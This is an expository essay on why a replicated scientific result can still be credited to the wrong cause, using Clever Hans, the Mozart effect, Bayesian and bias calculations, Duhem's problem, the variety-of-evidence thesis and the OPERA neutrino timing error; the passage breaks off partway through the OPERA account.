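# Reproducibility versus validity: why a result that replicates may be credited to the wrong cause

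## What replication shows and what it leaves open

Reproducibility and validity are two standards for judging an experimental finding. A finding is reproducible if the same procedure, run again, gives the same result. It is valid if the conclusion researchers draw from the result is true. In most experiments that conclusion names a cause, such as a drug that brought down a fever or a gene that controls a trait. Everyone who follows a procedure can get the same result even though the explanation given for it is false. One of the best-documented cases is that of Clever Hans, a horse that lived in Berlin at the start of the twentieth century.

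### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was showing visitors a horse named Hans that appeared to do arithmetic. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. Asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped nine, then ten, for nine tenths. He also listed the factors of 28, worked out dates, and spelled words using a table that assigned each letter a pair of numbers. Von Osten charged visitors nothing, but many still suspected a trick. Their suspicion weakened when the result was, in effect, replicated. A sceptical zoologist named Schillings questioned Hans in von Osten's absence and got correct answers. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen, including a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, looked for deliberate signals and reported none.

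Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst then ran the experiments that explained the horse's performance. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) describes giving Hans the same kind of problem under two conditions, one in which the questioner knew the answer and one in which nobody present did. He alternated the two so that no one could blame Hans's failures on tiredness or sulking. In the addition test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum.

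| Task | Correct when nobody knew the answer | Correct when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers from cards | 8% of 49 tests | 98% of 42 tests |
| Finding a named word among placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Over all the series Pfungst put the success rate at 90 to 100% with a knowing questioner and at 10% at most without one, and he ascribed the remaining hits to chance. (That ceiling is slightly generous to his case. A memory series of ten gave two correct answers, though one of them was the number 3, which Hans tapped on all sorts of occasions.)

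Hans depended on somebody who knew the answer, but how it reached him was still unclear, and the first guesses were wrong. Stumpf had expected a faint nasal whisper. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear a question that the questioner merely spoke inwardly, and he tested this. In 20 trials he blocked the supposed sound, for example by closing his nose and mouth, and 95% of the answers were wrong. In 28 trials he left it a path to the horse's ear, and every answer was right. This controlled comparison came out just as his theory predicted. But when Pfungst repeated it, he got correct answers in the blocked condition too, and the results were equally good when he did not ask the question even inwardly. He attributed von Osten's result to autosuggestion. Hans had always tapped too many times in the blocked trials, presumably because his master expected a failure and never gave him the sign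 to stop.

Pfungst used large blinders to show that Hans relied on seeing the questioner. In 35 tests Hans certainly could not see the questioner, and he got two right, or 6%. In 56 he could, and he got 89% right. Pfungst could not tell in another 11. An earlier set of blinders had been too small, which left 39 of 108 tests doubtful. Hans answered 72% of the doubtful ones correctly, so anyone who counted them as "not seen" would have concluded that he needed no visual sign. Popular retellings often confuse the blinder tests with the tests of whether the questioner's knowledge mattered. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, for example, gives 89% and 6% as the rates for when von Osten did and did not know the answer. This hides a step in the reasoning, because Pfungst learned from the knowledge tests that the answer came from the questioner, and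 from the blinder tests that Hans got it by sight.

Hans was responding to movements of the questioner's head. After setting a problem, the questioner bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up, too slightly for observers to notice unless they knew what to look for, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13, stayed bent until the count reached 20, and got 20. He asked for three plus four, stayed bent until 14, and got 14. The questioner's posture also explained why Hans tapped faster for large numbers, which admirers had attributed to intelligence. Von Osten leaned further forward when he expected a long count.

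Hans's performance was real, and it replicated. He responded to about forty people, though reliably only to von Osten, Schillings and, after some practice, Pfungst. The believers were wrong about its cause. Bringing in a new questioner was a sensible check against fraud, but it didn't remove the actual cause, because every questioner who knew the answer also moved his head.

### Reproducibility, replication, reliability and validity

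Authors disagree on what "reproducibility" and "replication" mean. Peng and Hicks (2020), in *Reproducible Research*, call a study reproducible when a second analyst can recover the original numbers from the original data and computer code, and they use "replication" for when an independent team collects new data. They add that some fields swap the two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* uses the terms interchangeably except when describing someone else's distinction.

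Reproducing a result from the same data does little to guarantee that it is valid. Peng and Hicks recall a 2006 paper, since retracted, in which Potti and colleagues claimed to predict from patterns of gene activity whether a patient would respond to chemotherapy. Keith Baggerly, Kevin Coombes and Jing Wang eventually reproduced the analysis, but only by deliberately putting errors into the code.

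For questions about causes, the useful sense of reproducibility is that the same procedure, run again to collect new data, gives the same result. Each such repeat is a replication. An exact replication keeps everything the experimenter thinks is relevant, while a varied replication deliberately changes something, such as the questioner, the measuring instrument or the population. Psychologists usually speak of "direct" and "conceptual" replication for roughly this contrast. "Exact" is relative because two experiments always differ at least in when they take place, as the philosopher Uljana Feest (2019) observes in *Why Replication Is Overrated*. Whoever repeats an experiment has to decide what may vary, and may decide wrongly. For example, a team that wrongly assumes the laboratory's temperature is irrelevant will not record it.

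A measure or procedure is reliable if it gives much the same reading each time. Validity concerns whether the conclusion is true, which for a causal conclusion means that the named cause did produce the result. Feest quotes the psychologist Rolf Zwaan as writing that replication studies provide evidence about the reliability of findings but little about their validity.

Methodologists divide validity further into four kinds, in a scheme that goes back to the psychologist Donald Campbell and his co-authors. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the two quantities really vary together or only seemed to by chance in one sample. Internal validity concerns whether the manipulation made the difference, rather than something else that changed along with it. Construct validity concerns whether the particular treatment and measure stand for the general things the researcher names, such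 as "stress" or "intelligence". External validity concerns whether the result holds for other people, places and times.

Different kinds of replication check different kinds of validity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a survey by Gómez, Juristo and Vegas that matches them. Repeating an experiment with nothing changed checks for sampling error, and so checks statistical conclusion validity. Changing the site, experimenter or apparatus checks internal validity, changing the measures checks construct validity, and changing the population checks external validity. The matching is a useful rule of thumb, but a change of experimenter helps only if it removes the hidden cause. Schillings was a new experimenter, and he did not expose the artefact, meaning a result that comes from the way the experiment is conducted and not from the thing under study.

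Crediting a result to the wrong cause violates internal validity, construct validity, or both. Statistical conclusion validity can still be perfect, as it was with Hans. Feest's main example is the "Mozart effect". In 1993 Rauscher, Shaw and Ky reported that people scored better on a spatial reasoning test after listening to a Mozart sonata for two pianos. Suppose the scores do rise, but because the piece is in a major key. Then the music caused the improvement, but "Mozart effect" is the wrong name for it. A researcher who believes in the name has a reason to check how familiar the listeners are with Mozart but no reason to try a piece in a minor key, so repeating the experiment doesn't reveal the mistake. Feest classes this as a failure of internal validity. It fits better under construct validity in the fourfold scheme, because the treatment worked and only its description is wrong.

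Some attempts to replicate the Mozart effect failed, but they had used other outcome measures, and Rauscher replied by narrowing the claim to the kind of spatial reasoning that the original test measures. Other critics proposed that the sonata worked because it was upbeat and put people in a good mood. Feest regards the effect as largely debunked, and notes that the argument was mostly about what the experimenters had manipulated and measured.

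### Three claims in one sentence

"Listening to Mozart improves spatial reasoning by priming the brain" would be an ordinary sort of sentence in a report of an experiment. It contains three claims, and they need different evidence:

1. The procedure gives this result.
2. The factor that the experimenter manipulated caused the result.
3. It did so by the proposed mechanism, meaning the parts and steps that lead from the cause to the effect.

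Exact replication supports the first claim. It supports the other two only to the extent that they depend on the first, because each successful replication equally supports any rival explanation that predicts the same result.

The first claim about Hans, that he would tap the answer to a sum if the questioner knew it, was true. The second, that the sum caused the number of taps, was true or false depending on how one described the factor. A different sum did produce a different number of taps, but Pfungst could leave out the question to the horse, because the taps depended on the number the questioner expected. The third claim, that Hans calculated, was false.

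Stumpf's early guess shows that someone can be right about the second claim and wrong about the third. He correctly suspected an unintentional signal from the questioner, but he thought it would be a sound. The tests in which the questioner didn't know the answer would have given the same result for a whisper as for a nod. They showed where the horse's answers came from, but the mechanism remained unknown until the horse was tested with blinders. Stumpf remarked that the question had changed during the inquiry from whether there were tricks to what the mechanism was. The commission had correctly concluded that there were no tricks, and part of the public took this as proof that the horse could think.

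### What a replication is worth

Karl Popper wrote in 1959 that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science." He defined a scientifically significant effect as one that anybody can regularly produce by carrying out the experiment as prescribed. Much of the present movement to reform research practice shares that view. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, published repeats of 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Almost all the originals had reported statistically significant effects, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects were on average about half the original size. Feldman, in *The value of replications goes beyond replicability*, calls replications essential and grossly undervalued, and asks for far more of them, by independent teams who register their plans in advance. An essay from the Good Science Project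 argues that without direct replication, researchers know much less about which findings are worth building on.

Reformers worry chiefly about results that arise from chance, small samples and selective reporting, and a careful repeat is a good way to catch those. A study that passes may still have the wrong explanation. *Replication*, a textbook chapter that broadly sides with the reformers, acknowledges that the large replication projects show whether a particular experimental effect recurs but provide much less evidence about whether the construct behind it is real.

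Feest argues from that gap that replication should not have a central place. Exact replication can at best rule out random error. It cannot rule out systematic error, which skews every run in the same direction, so it may show that there is some effect without showing which one. She thinks varied replication does not solve this problem because it assumes what is in question. Someone who repeats the Mozart study with a different piece and a different test has to assume that both versions capture the same effect, and if the results differ, they cannot tell why. She wants psychologists to focus on finding and testing possible systematic errors, which she calls exploration rather than replication.

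Sabina Leonelli's *Re-Thinking Reproducibility as a Criterion for Research Quality* (2018) objects to a single standard for all of science. It arranges kinds of research by how much control the researcher has over the conditions. Software developers control everything and can demand identical output from identical data. Clinical trials come close. In work on laboratory animals, food, bedding and lighting differ between laboratories and affect the animals' biology. A repeat that gives a different answer may be more informative there, since it can reveal a source of variation that nobody had considered. Archaeologists may have only one perishable find, which they cannot study again. Anthropologists who live among the people they study expect colleagues to make different observations. Leonelli also cites the philosopher John Norton, who denies that any general rule determines what a repeat is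 worth. That depends on background facts about the case, so a result may remain credible after a failed replication or incredible after a successful one.

Shiffrin, Börner and Stigler (2017), in *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility*, go further and call validity "likely an even more important concern" than reproducibility. They say that every scientist knows of invalid conclusions that researchers have reproduced many times, and that invalid reports can do more harm than irreproducible ones. They offer little argument for this, and their example, studies of extrasensory perception, supports it poorly. By their own account, such results recur mostly because researchers repeat the same bad practices, such as weak statistical criteria and selective reporting. Stricter replication addresses those problems, and when Daryl Bem published evidence for extrasensory perception in 2011, three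 independent attempts to repeat it failed. A stricter test also counted against the claim in another of their examples. In the nineteenth century many people believed that the noise of battle brought on rain, and a survey of American Civil War officers produced a book of confirming instances. Nobody had asked the officers about battles after which it stayed dry. Congress paid for a trial with cannons in Texas, and no reliable rain followed. Hans is a better example for their thesis, because his performance did not depend on sloppy statistics and would have held up in larger samples.

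In *Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences*, Sikorski and Andreoletti (2023) defend against sceptics what they call the orthodox view, that replications are always of some use. Their most persuasive point is that psychologists need to know which patterns of behaviour are stable before they can tell what a theory should explain. A result that does not recur is usually false, or else true only in circumstances too narrow to be useful, so it is premature to argue over its cause. They grant that a successful repeat adds little where confidence in a result is already high, but the record of the large replication projects gives psychologists little reason for such confidence. They also reply to Feest that any experiment might contain an unnoticed confounder, an extra factor that varies along with the intended one, so if that possibility made replications worthless, it would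 make first experiments worthless too.

This reply succeeds on the question of whether to replicate. Feest does not really deny it, since she allows that exact replication can expose poor statistics. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "replication" means. In *Towards a Mature Science of Other Minds*, a thesis on research into animal cognition, Beasley (2023) proposes to count as a replication any experiment that a researcher presents as a test of a hypothesis about the causal structure of an earlier effect. Pfungst's trials with a questioner who did not know the answer were replications of von Osten's demonstrations under that definition, but exploration under Feest's. Under either definition, it was from these trials that the investigators learned something new about the cause.

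Sikorski and Andreoletti are less convincing about large numbers of replications. They say that one replication may mislead, but that as replications multiply the combined results "will converge toward the truth", so long as each is of acceptable methodological quality. Their argument depends almost entirely on that condition, and it is hard for experimenters to know whether their own experiment meets it. The early trials with Hans had a sceptical questioner, an absent owner and expert observers watching for signals. A hundred more trials like them would have made the false conclusion that the horse could count look better supported.

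## Why repeating an experiment cannot separate explanations that predict the same result

Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, gives a way to work out what a hundred more trials with Clever Hans would have been worth. In its odds form the rule compares two explanations of a result E. Here one is M, the mechanism that a researcher proposes, and the other is A, an artefact:

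P(M | E) / P(A | E) = [P(M) / P(A)] × [P(E | M) / P(E | A)]

The vertical bar means "given". The first bracket is the prior odds, or how much more probable M seemed than A before the experiment. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if M is true divided by its probability if A is true. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, which a reasonable person should hold after seeing the result.

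Each further success multiplies the odds by the same likelihood ratio, provided the repeats are independent of one another under either explanation. If M and A make the result equally probable, that ratio is 1, so the researcher's odds after a thousand successes are the same as before the first run.

Successful repeats make the mechanism more credible, but only because they make chance a less likely explanation. Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 0.5 to chance, 0.3 to the mechanism and 0.2 to an artefact. The result has probability 0.05 under chance and 0.8 under either of the other explanations. After one success, the researcher updates by multiplying each prior by the matching probability, which gives 0.025, 0.24 and 0.16, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.425.

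| | Chance | Mechanism | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| After one success | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| After two | 0.004 | 0.598 | 0.398 |
| After five | 0.000001 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The mechanism's probability doubles from 0.3 to about 0.6, with most of the rise after the first success, and the artefact's doubles from 0.2 to about 0.4. As chance becomes less probable, the other two explanations keep their original ratio of 3 to 2, so the mechanism's probability cannot exceed 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. A failed repeat would not separate them either, since it has probability 0.2 under both. The main danger is to a researcher who has never thought of the artefact and so gives it no probability, because the same five successes would make that researcher nearly certain of the mechanism.

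In practice, two explanations rarely predict exactly the same success rate. If the artefact produced the result 70% of the time and the mechanism 80%, exact repeats would eventually separate them. But if the mechanism were the true explanation, it would take about 116 repeats on average to multiply the odds in its favour by 20. This also assumes that each explanation predicts a definite rate. Somebody who suspects an artefact can seldom say whether it would produce the result 70% or 80% of the time, and if it could produce either rate, exact repeats cannot separate it from the mechanism.

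### More data and a constant bias

The same thing happens when researchers measure a quantity instead of counting successes. An average of n readings misses the true value by a fixed amount, the bias, plus a random deviation that differs from one study to the next. Square the miss and average it over many studies. The random deviations cancel out except where they multiply themselves, which leaves

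mean squared error = bias² + variance / n

where the variance is the square of the readings' standard deviation, their typical scatter. Only the second term contains n.

If a scale reads 3 grams too high on average, and its readings have a standard deviation of 10 grams, the average of 25 readings has a mean squared error of 9 + 100/25 = 13. With 2,500 readings, the mean squared error is 9 + 100/2,500 = 9.04. Taking a hundred times as many readings reduces the typical error, which is the square root of these figures, from 3.6 grams to 3.0.

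The confidence interval, the range usually reported around an estimate, shrinks much faster. A typical 95% interval runs from 49.1 to 56.9 grams with 25 readings, which includes the true weight, but from 52.6 to 53.4 with 2,500, which excludes it. Because of the bias, the 95% interval from the smaller study contains the true weight only about 68% of the time, and the interval from the larger one practically never does. Two laboratories with similarly faulty scales would also agree far more closely after 2,500 readings each than after 25, so the larger study is more reproducible even though it gives stronger support to a wrong weight.

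### False results with a high reproducibility rate

In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) prove that the reproducibility rate can be arbitrarily close to 0 for some true results and arbitrarily close to 1 for some false ones. They define a study by the statistical model the researchers assume, the size and form of the data set, the method of analysis, the background knowledge, and the rule for deciding what counts as the result. If other researchers repeat the study many times, the proportion of repeats that give the original result settles towards a fixed number, which is the reproducibility rate. This rate depends on the process that generates the data, but also on the assumed model and the methods.

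*Openness and Reproducibility* (Baumgaertner, Devezer and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example. A researcher wants to know what proportion of a population of ravens is black, draws a random sample, and applies an estimator, a rule for turning data into an estimate, that always returns one half. Every repeat gives one half whether 10% or 90% of the ravens are black, so the likelihood ratio between any two proportions is 1. Baumgaertner and colleagues admit that the example is contrived, but point out that a mistake in a complicated piece of code could have the same effect, and two laboratories that share the code would then confirm each other's error.

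In a more realistic case, Devezer and colleagues simulate a regression, which estimates how much one quantity, Y, changes with each unit of another, X. The true change is 20, but the recorded values of X contain random measurement error, and the analyst uses a model that treats them as exact. With a sample of 100, this model gives a 95% confidence interval of 7.94 to 12.37, while the correct model gives 19.86 to 20.21.

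Random error in the readings of X has a systematic effect on the slope. It spreads the points sideways without moving them up or down, which always flattens the fitted line. If the true slope is 20 and about half the variance in the recorded X values is error, the estimate will be near 10. Another analyst who uses the same instrument and the same model will therefore also get an estimate near 10. A bigger sample makes the problem worse, as the bias formula predicts. With 500 observations, it takes less measurement error than with 50 to reduce the chance of capturing the true slope to zero. When the measurement error is ten times as large as the sampling error, the study almost always finds no effect, even though the true slope is still 20.

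Devezer and colleagues also follow an imaginary scientist who keeps whichever design changes make the results more reproducible. The scientist's estimate of the slope starts about 13 units from the true value and is still 13 units off when reproducibility reaches its maximum. Another series of equally sensible-looking steps leads to an estimate 15 units off. A scientist who doesn't know the model is wrong gets no feedback about whether the true slope is higher or lower than the estimate.

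They list conditions that must hold if true results are to reproduce and false ones are not:

- The true answer is among those that the analysis can return.
- The assumed model correctly describes how the data arise.
- The statistics that the researchers compute carry enough information about the quantity of interest.
- The data can tell different values of that quantity apart, which statisticians call identifiability.
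- The adjustable settings of the method suit the purpose. A significance test that rejects every hypothesis it meets is perfectly reproducible.
- The method has no unknown bias.
- The sample represents the population.

Devezer and colleagues call these conditions necessary but do not claim they are sufficient. An exact replication reuses the original's model, method, settings and sampling procedure. If any of these was flawed in the original, the replication has the same flaw, and agreement between the two results does not reveal it.

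The proofs show that false results can reproduce, but not that they often do. Devezer and Buzbas go much further in a later paper, *Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate*, concluding that replications are generally unfit to isolate signal from noise or to separate true results from false ones. As evidence, they cite their own simulation of a scientific community, whose members sometimes found the true model but could not reproduce the result, and sometimes reached 100% reproducibility without ever settling on the true model.

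Devezer and Buzbas overstate the case about noise. Chance variation between samples never disappears, as they argue, but a researcher only needs to make chance an unlikely explanation. In the worked example, five successes cut the probability of that explanation from a half to one in a million. Devezer and Buzbas also acknowledge that repeats can gradually add evidence for a result and make an estimate more precise. They are right, however, that exact repeats won't expose a systematic error.

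### Duhem's problem

A hypothesis predicts a particular result only in combination with other assumptions, including those about the model, the instrument and the sample. Philosophers call these auxiliary assumptions, and the French physicist Pierre Duhem made them central to his account of experiment early in the twentieth century. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem argues that testing a theory is logically less simple in physics than in physiology, because a physicist cannot even read an instrument without relying on theories about how it works. He concludes, in a sentence quoted in *Five Duhemian Theses* (1975), that an experiment in physics always tests several hypotheses together and never one alone. When a prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one.

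Duhem was writing about failed predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls his difficulty "holist" underdetermination and distinguishes it from a "contrastive" kind, in which the same evidence supports rival theories equally well. A replicated success raises the contrastive problem. Both problems arise because a hypothesis predicts results only together with other assumptions. "Hans can calculate" predicts correct taps only with assumptions such as "Hans understands the question". The rival explanation, that Hans cannot calculate and something else tells him when to stop, also predicts correct taps. To rule it out, the commission of 1904 assumed that anyone giving signals would do so deliberately and that experts could spot them. Every new trial with a questioner who knew the answer relied on that assumption without testing it.

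*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) shows how Bayes' rule can divide credit and blame between a hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions. In one example, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.10, and the theory of how the instrument works starts with a probability of 0.26. If that theory is false, the instrument gives a positive report half the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. A positive report then raises the probability of the hypothesis to about 0.16 but lowers that of the theory to about 0.07. When an instrument of doubtful quality reports something improbable, the report can therefore count more against the instrument than for the hypothesis.

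These figures assume that the hypothesis and the theory of the instrument are independent, but often both belong to one larger theory. If the theory of the instrument has a probability of 0.8 when the hypothesis is true and 0.2 when it is false, the same report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.20. Two researchers can therefore agree about the data and reason correctly, yet divide the credit differently because they began with different views about the auxiliary assumptions. Repeating the experiment exactly does not resolve their disagreement if the instrument has a fault that recurs each time.

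### What varied replications add

One objection is that real replications are never exact. Laboratories, staff, equipment and participants change, and these changes should eventually expose an artefact that depended on one of them. This objection rests on what philosophers of science call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. For example, a second positive report should provide stronger support if it comes from a different instrument.

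Bovens and Hartmann tested the thesis in a simple probabilistic model. An instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, and nobody knows which. A randomiser gives a positive report with some fixed probability, whatever the facts are. If both reports concern the same prediction, a second positive report always raises the probability of the hypothesis, whether it comes from the same instrument or an independent one. But a report from an independent instrument does not always raise it more. In one example, each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and a randomiser gives positive reports 20% of the time. The hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.50, and two positive reports raise it to 0.80 if they come from one instrument but only to 0.77 if they come from two.

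A randomiser would probably have contradicted itself, so two matching reports from one machine suggest that it is not answering at random, which makes both reports more believable. In this model, one instrument is better than two when the probability that an instrument is unreliable, multiplied by the probability that a randomiser gives a negative report, exceeds one half. In the example, the product is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

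This exception has little bearing on artefacts, because an instrument with a systematic error gives consistent results. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) replaced the randomiser with a source that always gives the same answer, and fully independent sources were then always better than a shared one. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau and Grenier) extended the model to hypotheses with several testable consequences. In one of its examples, the source is 75% likely to be reliable. If it is unreliable, there is a 33% chance that it always gives a positive report, and otherwise it always gives a negative one. Each consequence has a probability of 33% if the hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false. A first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. How much another positive report adds depends on where it comes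 from. Claveau and Grenier give the figures for a shared source, and their formulas yield the other two.

| The second positive report comes from | Probability of the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| The same source, checking the same consequence | 0.79 |
| The same source, checking a different consequence | 0.67 |
| An independent source, checking the same consequence | 0.94 |
| An independent source, checking a different consequence | 0.93 |

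The exact repeat adds nothing, because a source that is either right or always gives a positive report was certain to give the same answer to the same question. The drop to 0.67 occurs because even a true hypothesis produces each consequence only a third of the time, so two different positive reports from one source make it more likely that the source always gives a positive report. The probability of that bias rises from 0.08 at the start to 0.39 after one report and 0.67 after two. A researcher who tests one prediction after another with the same questionable instrument may therefore have less reason to believe the theory at the end than after the first test.

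Claveau and Grenier find that exceptions of this kind are common. When the source is shared, checking a second consequence is worse than rechecking the first in 28% of the combinations of values that the model allows. More exceptions arise when sources are only partly independent, as when two teams use different apparatus but make the same questionable assumption. Some of these involve sources that are probably reliable. Such percentages are not probabilities, since nobody knows how often real research falls into each part of the range. Moving from a shared source to fully independent ones always helps, but Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

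Both of these models treat an unreliable source as completely cut off from the facts. Osimani and Landes use a less extreme model in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*. Their good instruments make random errors, and their biased ones tend to give positive reports but don't always do so, as a drug trial might if the manufacturer paid for it. Whether it is better to repeat an experiment or vary it depends on how many false positives each kind of instrument produces for every true one. The full study, *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), finds that the variety of evidence thesis fails much less often than in the earlier models. It holds in most realistic cases, where a biased instrument is heavily biased, which are also the cases where experimenters most need it to hold.

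Diversity alone is still a poor guide to choosing the next experiment. Baumgaertner and colleagues describe two ways of sampling ravens. One team stops after seeing a set number of birds, and another stops after seeing a set number of white ones. The designs need different probability models, but the usual estimate is the same in both, the share of black birds in the sample. Suppose that black ravens are easier to see against snow, an assumption that is not part of the original example. Both teams will then overestimate the share of black birds, and their agreement is no evidence against this bias. Schillings's session with Hans in von Osten's absence was the same kind of varied replication.

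Varying an experiment changes the likelihood ratio between two explanations when they predict different chances of success for the new version. In the worked example, after five successful exact repeats, the probability was 0.6 for the mechanism and 0.4 for the artefact. Suppose the experimenter now changes the procedure to remove the artefact, so that without a real mechanism the result would appear only 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a success is then 0.8 / 0.05, or 16. A single success raises the probability of the mechanism from 0.6 to 0.96, while a single failure lowers it to 0.24.

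Bovens and Hartmann discuss an "eliminative" account of variety that comes close to this. On that account, evidence is more varied the less probable it is under the competing hypotheses. Fever and vomiting fit Lyme disease but also many other illnesses, whereas a recent tick bite and the characteristic rash fit few others. Bovens and Hartmann object that this stretches the ordinary meaning of "varied", since it would allow one symptom to be more varied than another. They are right about the word, but choosing between a mechanism and an artefact depends on excluding rival explanations, which a single well-chosen observation can do.

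The experimenter usually cannot be sure that a change has removed the artefact. If there is only an even chance that it did, the probability of success under the artefact explanation is still about 0.43. One success then raises the probability of the mechanism from 0.6 to 0.74, whereas it would rise to 0.96 if the artefact had certainly been removed. Repeating the changed experiment does not make up the difference. After five successes the probability levels off at 0.75, because the remaining doubt is about whether the change worked, and every repeat relies on the same change.

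A change to the procedure may also disable the mechanism. If it is as likely to do that as to remove the artefact, the probability of success falls equally under both explanations and the likelihood ratio returns to 1. Feest's complaint about varied replication is sound on this point, and Devezer and Buzbas share it. They add that a series of loosely similar repeats can create a misleading impression of success, because its success rate converges on the average reproducibility rate of all the different experiments in it. A result that would almost never recur under the original procedure could therefore appear to replicate 80% of the time.

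The remedy is to check separately what the change did. Pfungst designed the whispered sums so that the questioner would not know the answer, and Hans's correct answers in the ordinary trials in between showed that the horse was still willing and able to perform. Suppose a calculating horse would be right 90% of the time in both kinds of trial, while a horse that relied on the questioner would be right 90% of the time in ordinary trials but only 10% when nobody knew the answer. Then each correct answer in an ordinary trial would not change the odds in favour of calculation, and each wrong answer when nobody knew the sum would divide those odds by nine.

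## Measurement errors that repeat

In 2011, physicists encountered a real case like the hypothetical scale that reads 3 grams too high. The OPERA experiment had timed more than 15,000 neutrinos, and they appeared to have travelled slightly faster than light. The result was the same in each year of data and in a purpose-built rerun, but the main cause was a loose connector.

### OPERA's early neutrinos

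Neutrinos are particles with almost no mass, and nearly all of them pass straight through rock. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sent a beam of them through the Earth's crust to the OPERA detector, about 730 km away under the Gran Sasso massif in Italy. Light would cover the distance in about 2.44 milliseconds. In September 2011 the OPERA team announced that the neutrinos were arriving 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would. Two months later, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) revised the figure to 57.8 nanoseconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.8 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 6 to 8.

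In CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, the team's spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, said that months of checks had found no instrumental effect that could explain the result. He asked for independent measurements, and the team did not claim that Einstein was wrong. Earlier evidence was mixed. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, though at much lower energies. The MINOS experiment, whose flight path was about as long as OPERA's, had measured neutrinos exceeding the speed of light by 51 parts per million, give or take 29. That was weak evidence, but it agreed with OPERA's 24 parts per million, so someone who merely counted matching results could have taken it as a replication.

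To time the flight, the team needed clocks at both ends and a way to carry the time from one device to the next:

1. At CERN, protons leave an accelerator and strike a graphite target, producing particles that decay into neutrinos. A sensor in the beam line records when the protons pass.
2. Satellite receivers and atomic clocks keep the two laboratories in step to about 2 nanoseconds.
3. At Gran Sasso the satellite receiver is on the surface. Every millisecond it sends a light pulse down an 8.3 km optical fibre to OPERA's master clock.
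4. The master clock passes the time on to electronic cards in the detector, which count in steps of 10 nanoseconds and start again from zero every 0.6 seconds.
5. When a neutrino hits something in the detector, a card stamps the event with its current count.

The team had to measure the delay at each step and correct for it. The fibre alone accounted for 40,996 nanoseconds. If a pulse takes longer to come down the fibre than the team thinks, the underground clock runs behind, and the recorded arrival time of every neutrino is too early.

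The team had measured the fibre delay in 2006 and again in 2007, using two different methods that agreed. Germany's national metrology institute had verified the link between the laboratories. The team had also split its data by year, season, beam intensity, and day and night, and found no significant differences. Such comparisons can reveal an intermittent error but not one that was present throughout.

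### What the short-pulse rerun excluded

An obvious weak point of the original measurement was that each burst of protons lasted 10,500 nanoseconds and nobody could tell which proton had produced a given neutrino. The team therefore added up the recorded shapes of the bursts and found the time shift that best fit the neutrino arrivals to the combined shape. In *Can the neutrino speed anomaly be defended?* (Knobloch, 2011), a CERN physicist pointed out that nearly all the information was in the beginning and end of the burst, when the beam switched on and off. He estimated that the software filter used to clean up the recorded shape could have delayed it by 30 to 60 nanoseconds. The beam might also have moved across the target at those moments, so that the pattern of neutrinos no longer matched that of the protons. Either effect could have accounted for much of the anomaly.

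Between 22 October and 6 November 2011, CERN ran a special beam with proton pulses 3 nanoseconds long and 524 nanoseconds apart. The team could match each neutrino to its own pulse, so errors in the assumed burst shape could no longer affect the result. Knobloch had noted in advance that his objections would not apply to such a test. OPERA kept 20 neutrinos from the run, and they again arrived about 60 nanoseconds early. Their average had a statistical uncertainty of 3.7 nanoseconds, smaller than that of the 15,223 neutrinos in the main analysis.

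CERN correctly announced that the rerun had eliminated one possible systematic error. If the burst shape had caused the anomaly, the early arrival should have disappeared, so the rerun was strong evidence against that explanation. But CERN also said that the test "confirms the accuracy of OPERA's timing measurement", which overstated the result. The new neutrinos got their time stamps from the same fibre and master clock as the old ones, so a fault in either would have produced an early arrival in the rerun just as surely as faster-than-light neutrinos would, giving a likelihood ratio of about 1 between those two explanations.

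### Two faults with opposite effects

*Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (Giacomelli, 2012), an OPERA member's account, describes how the team found the faults. The team could not remeasure the fibre delay until the beam had shut down for the winter. In early December 2011, it found that the delay was about 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006. The fibre's connector was not properly screwed in, so less light reached the master clock. The clock registers a pulse when an electrical signal rises past a set level, and with less light the signal rose more slowly and passed that level later. After a technician tightened the connector, the delay returned to its old value.

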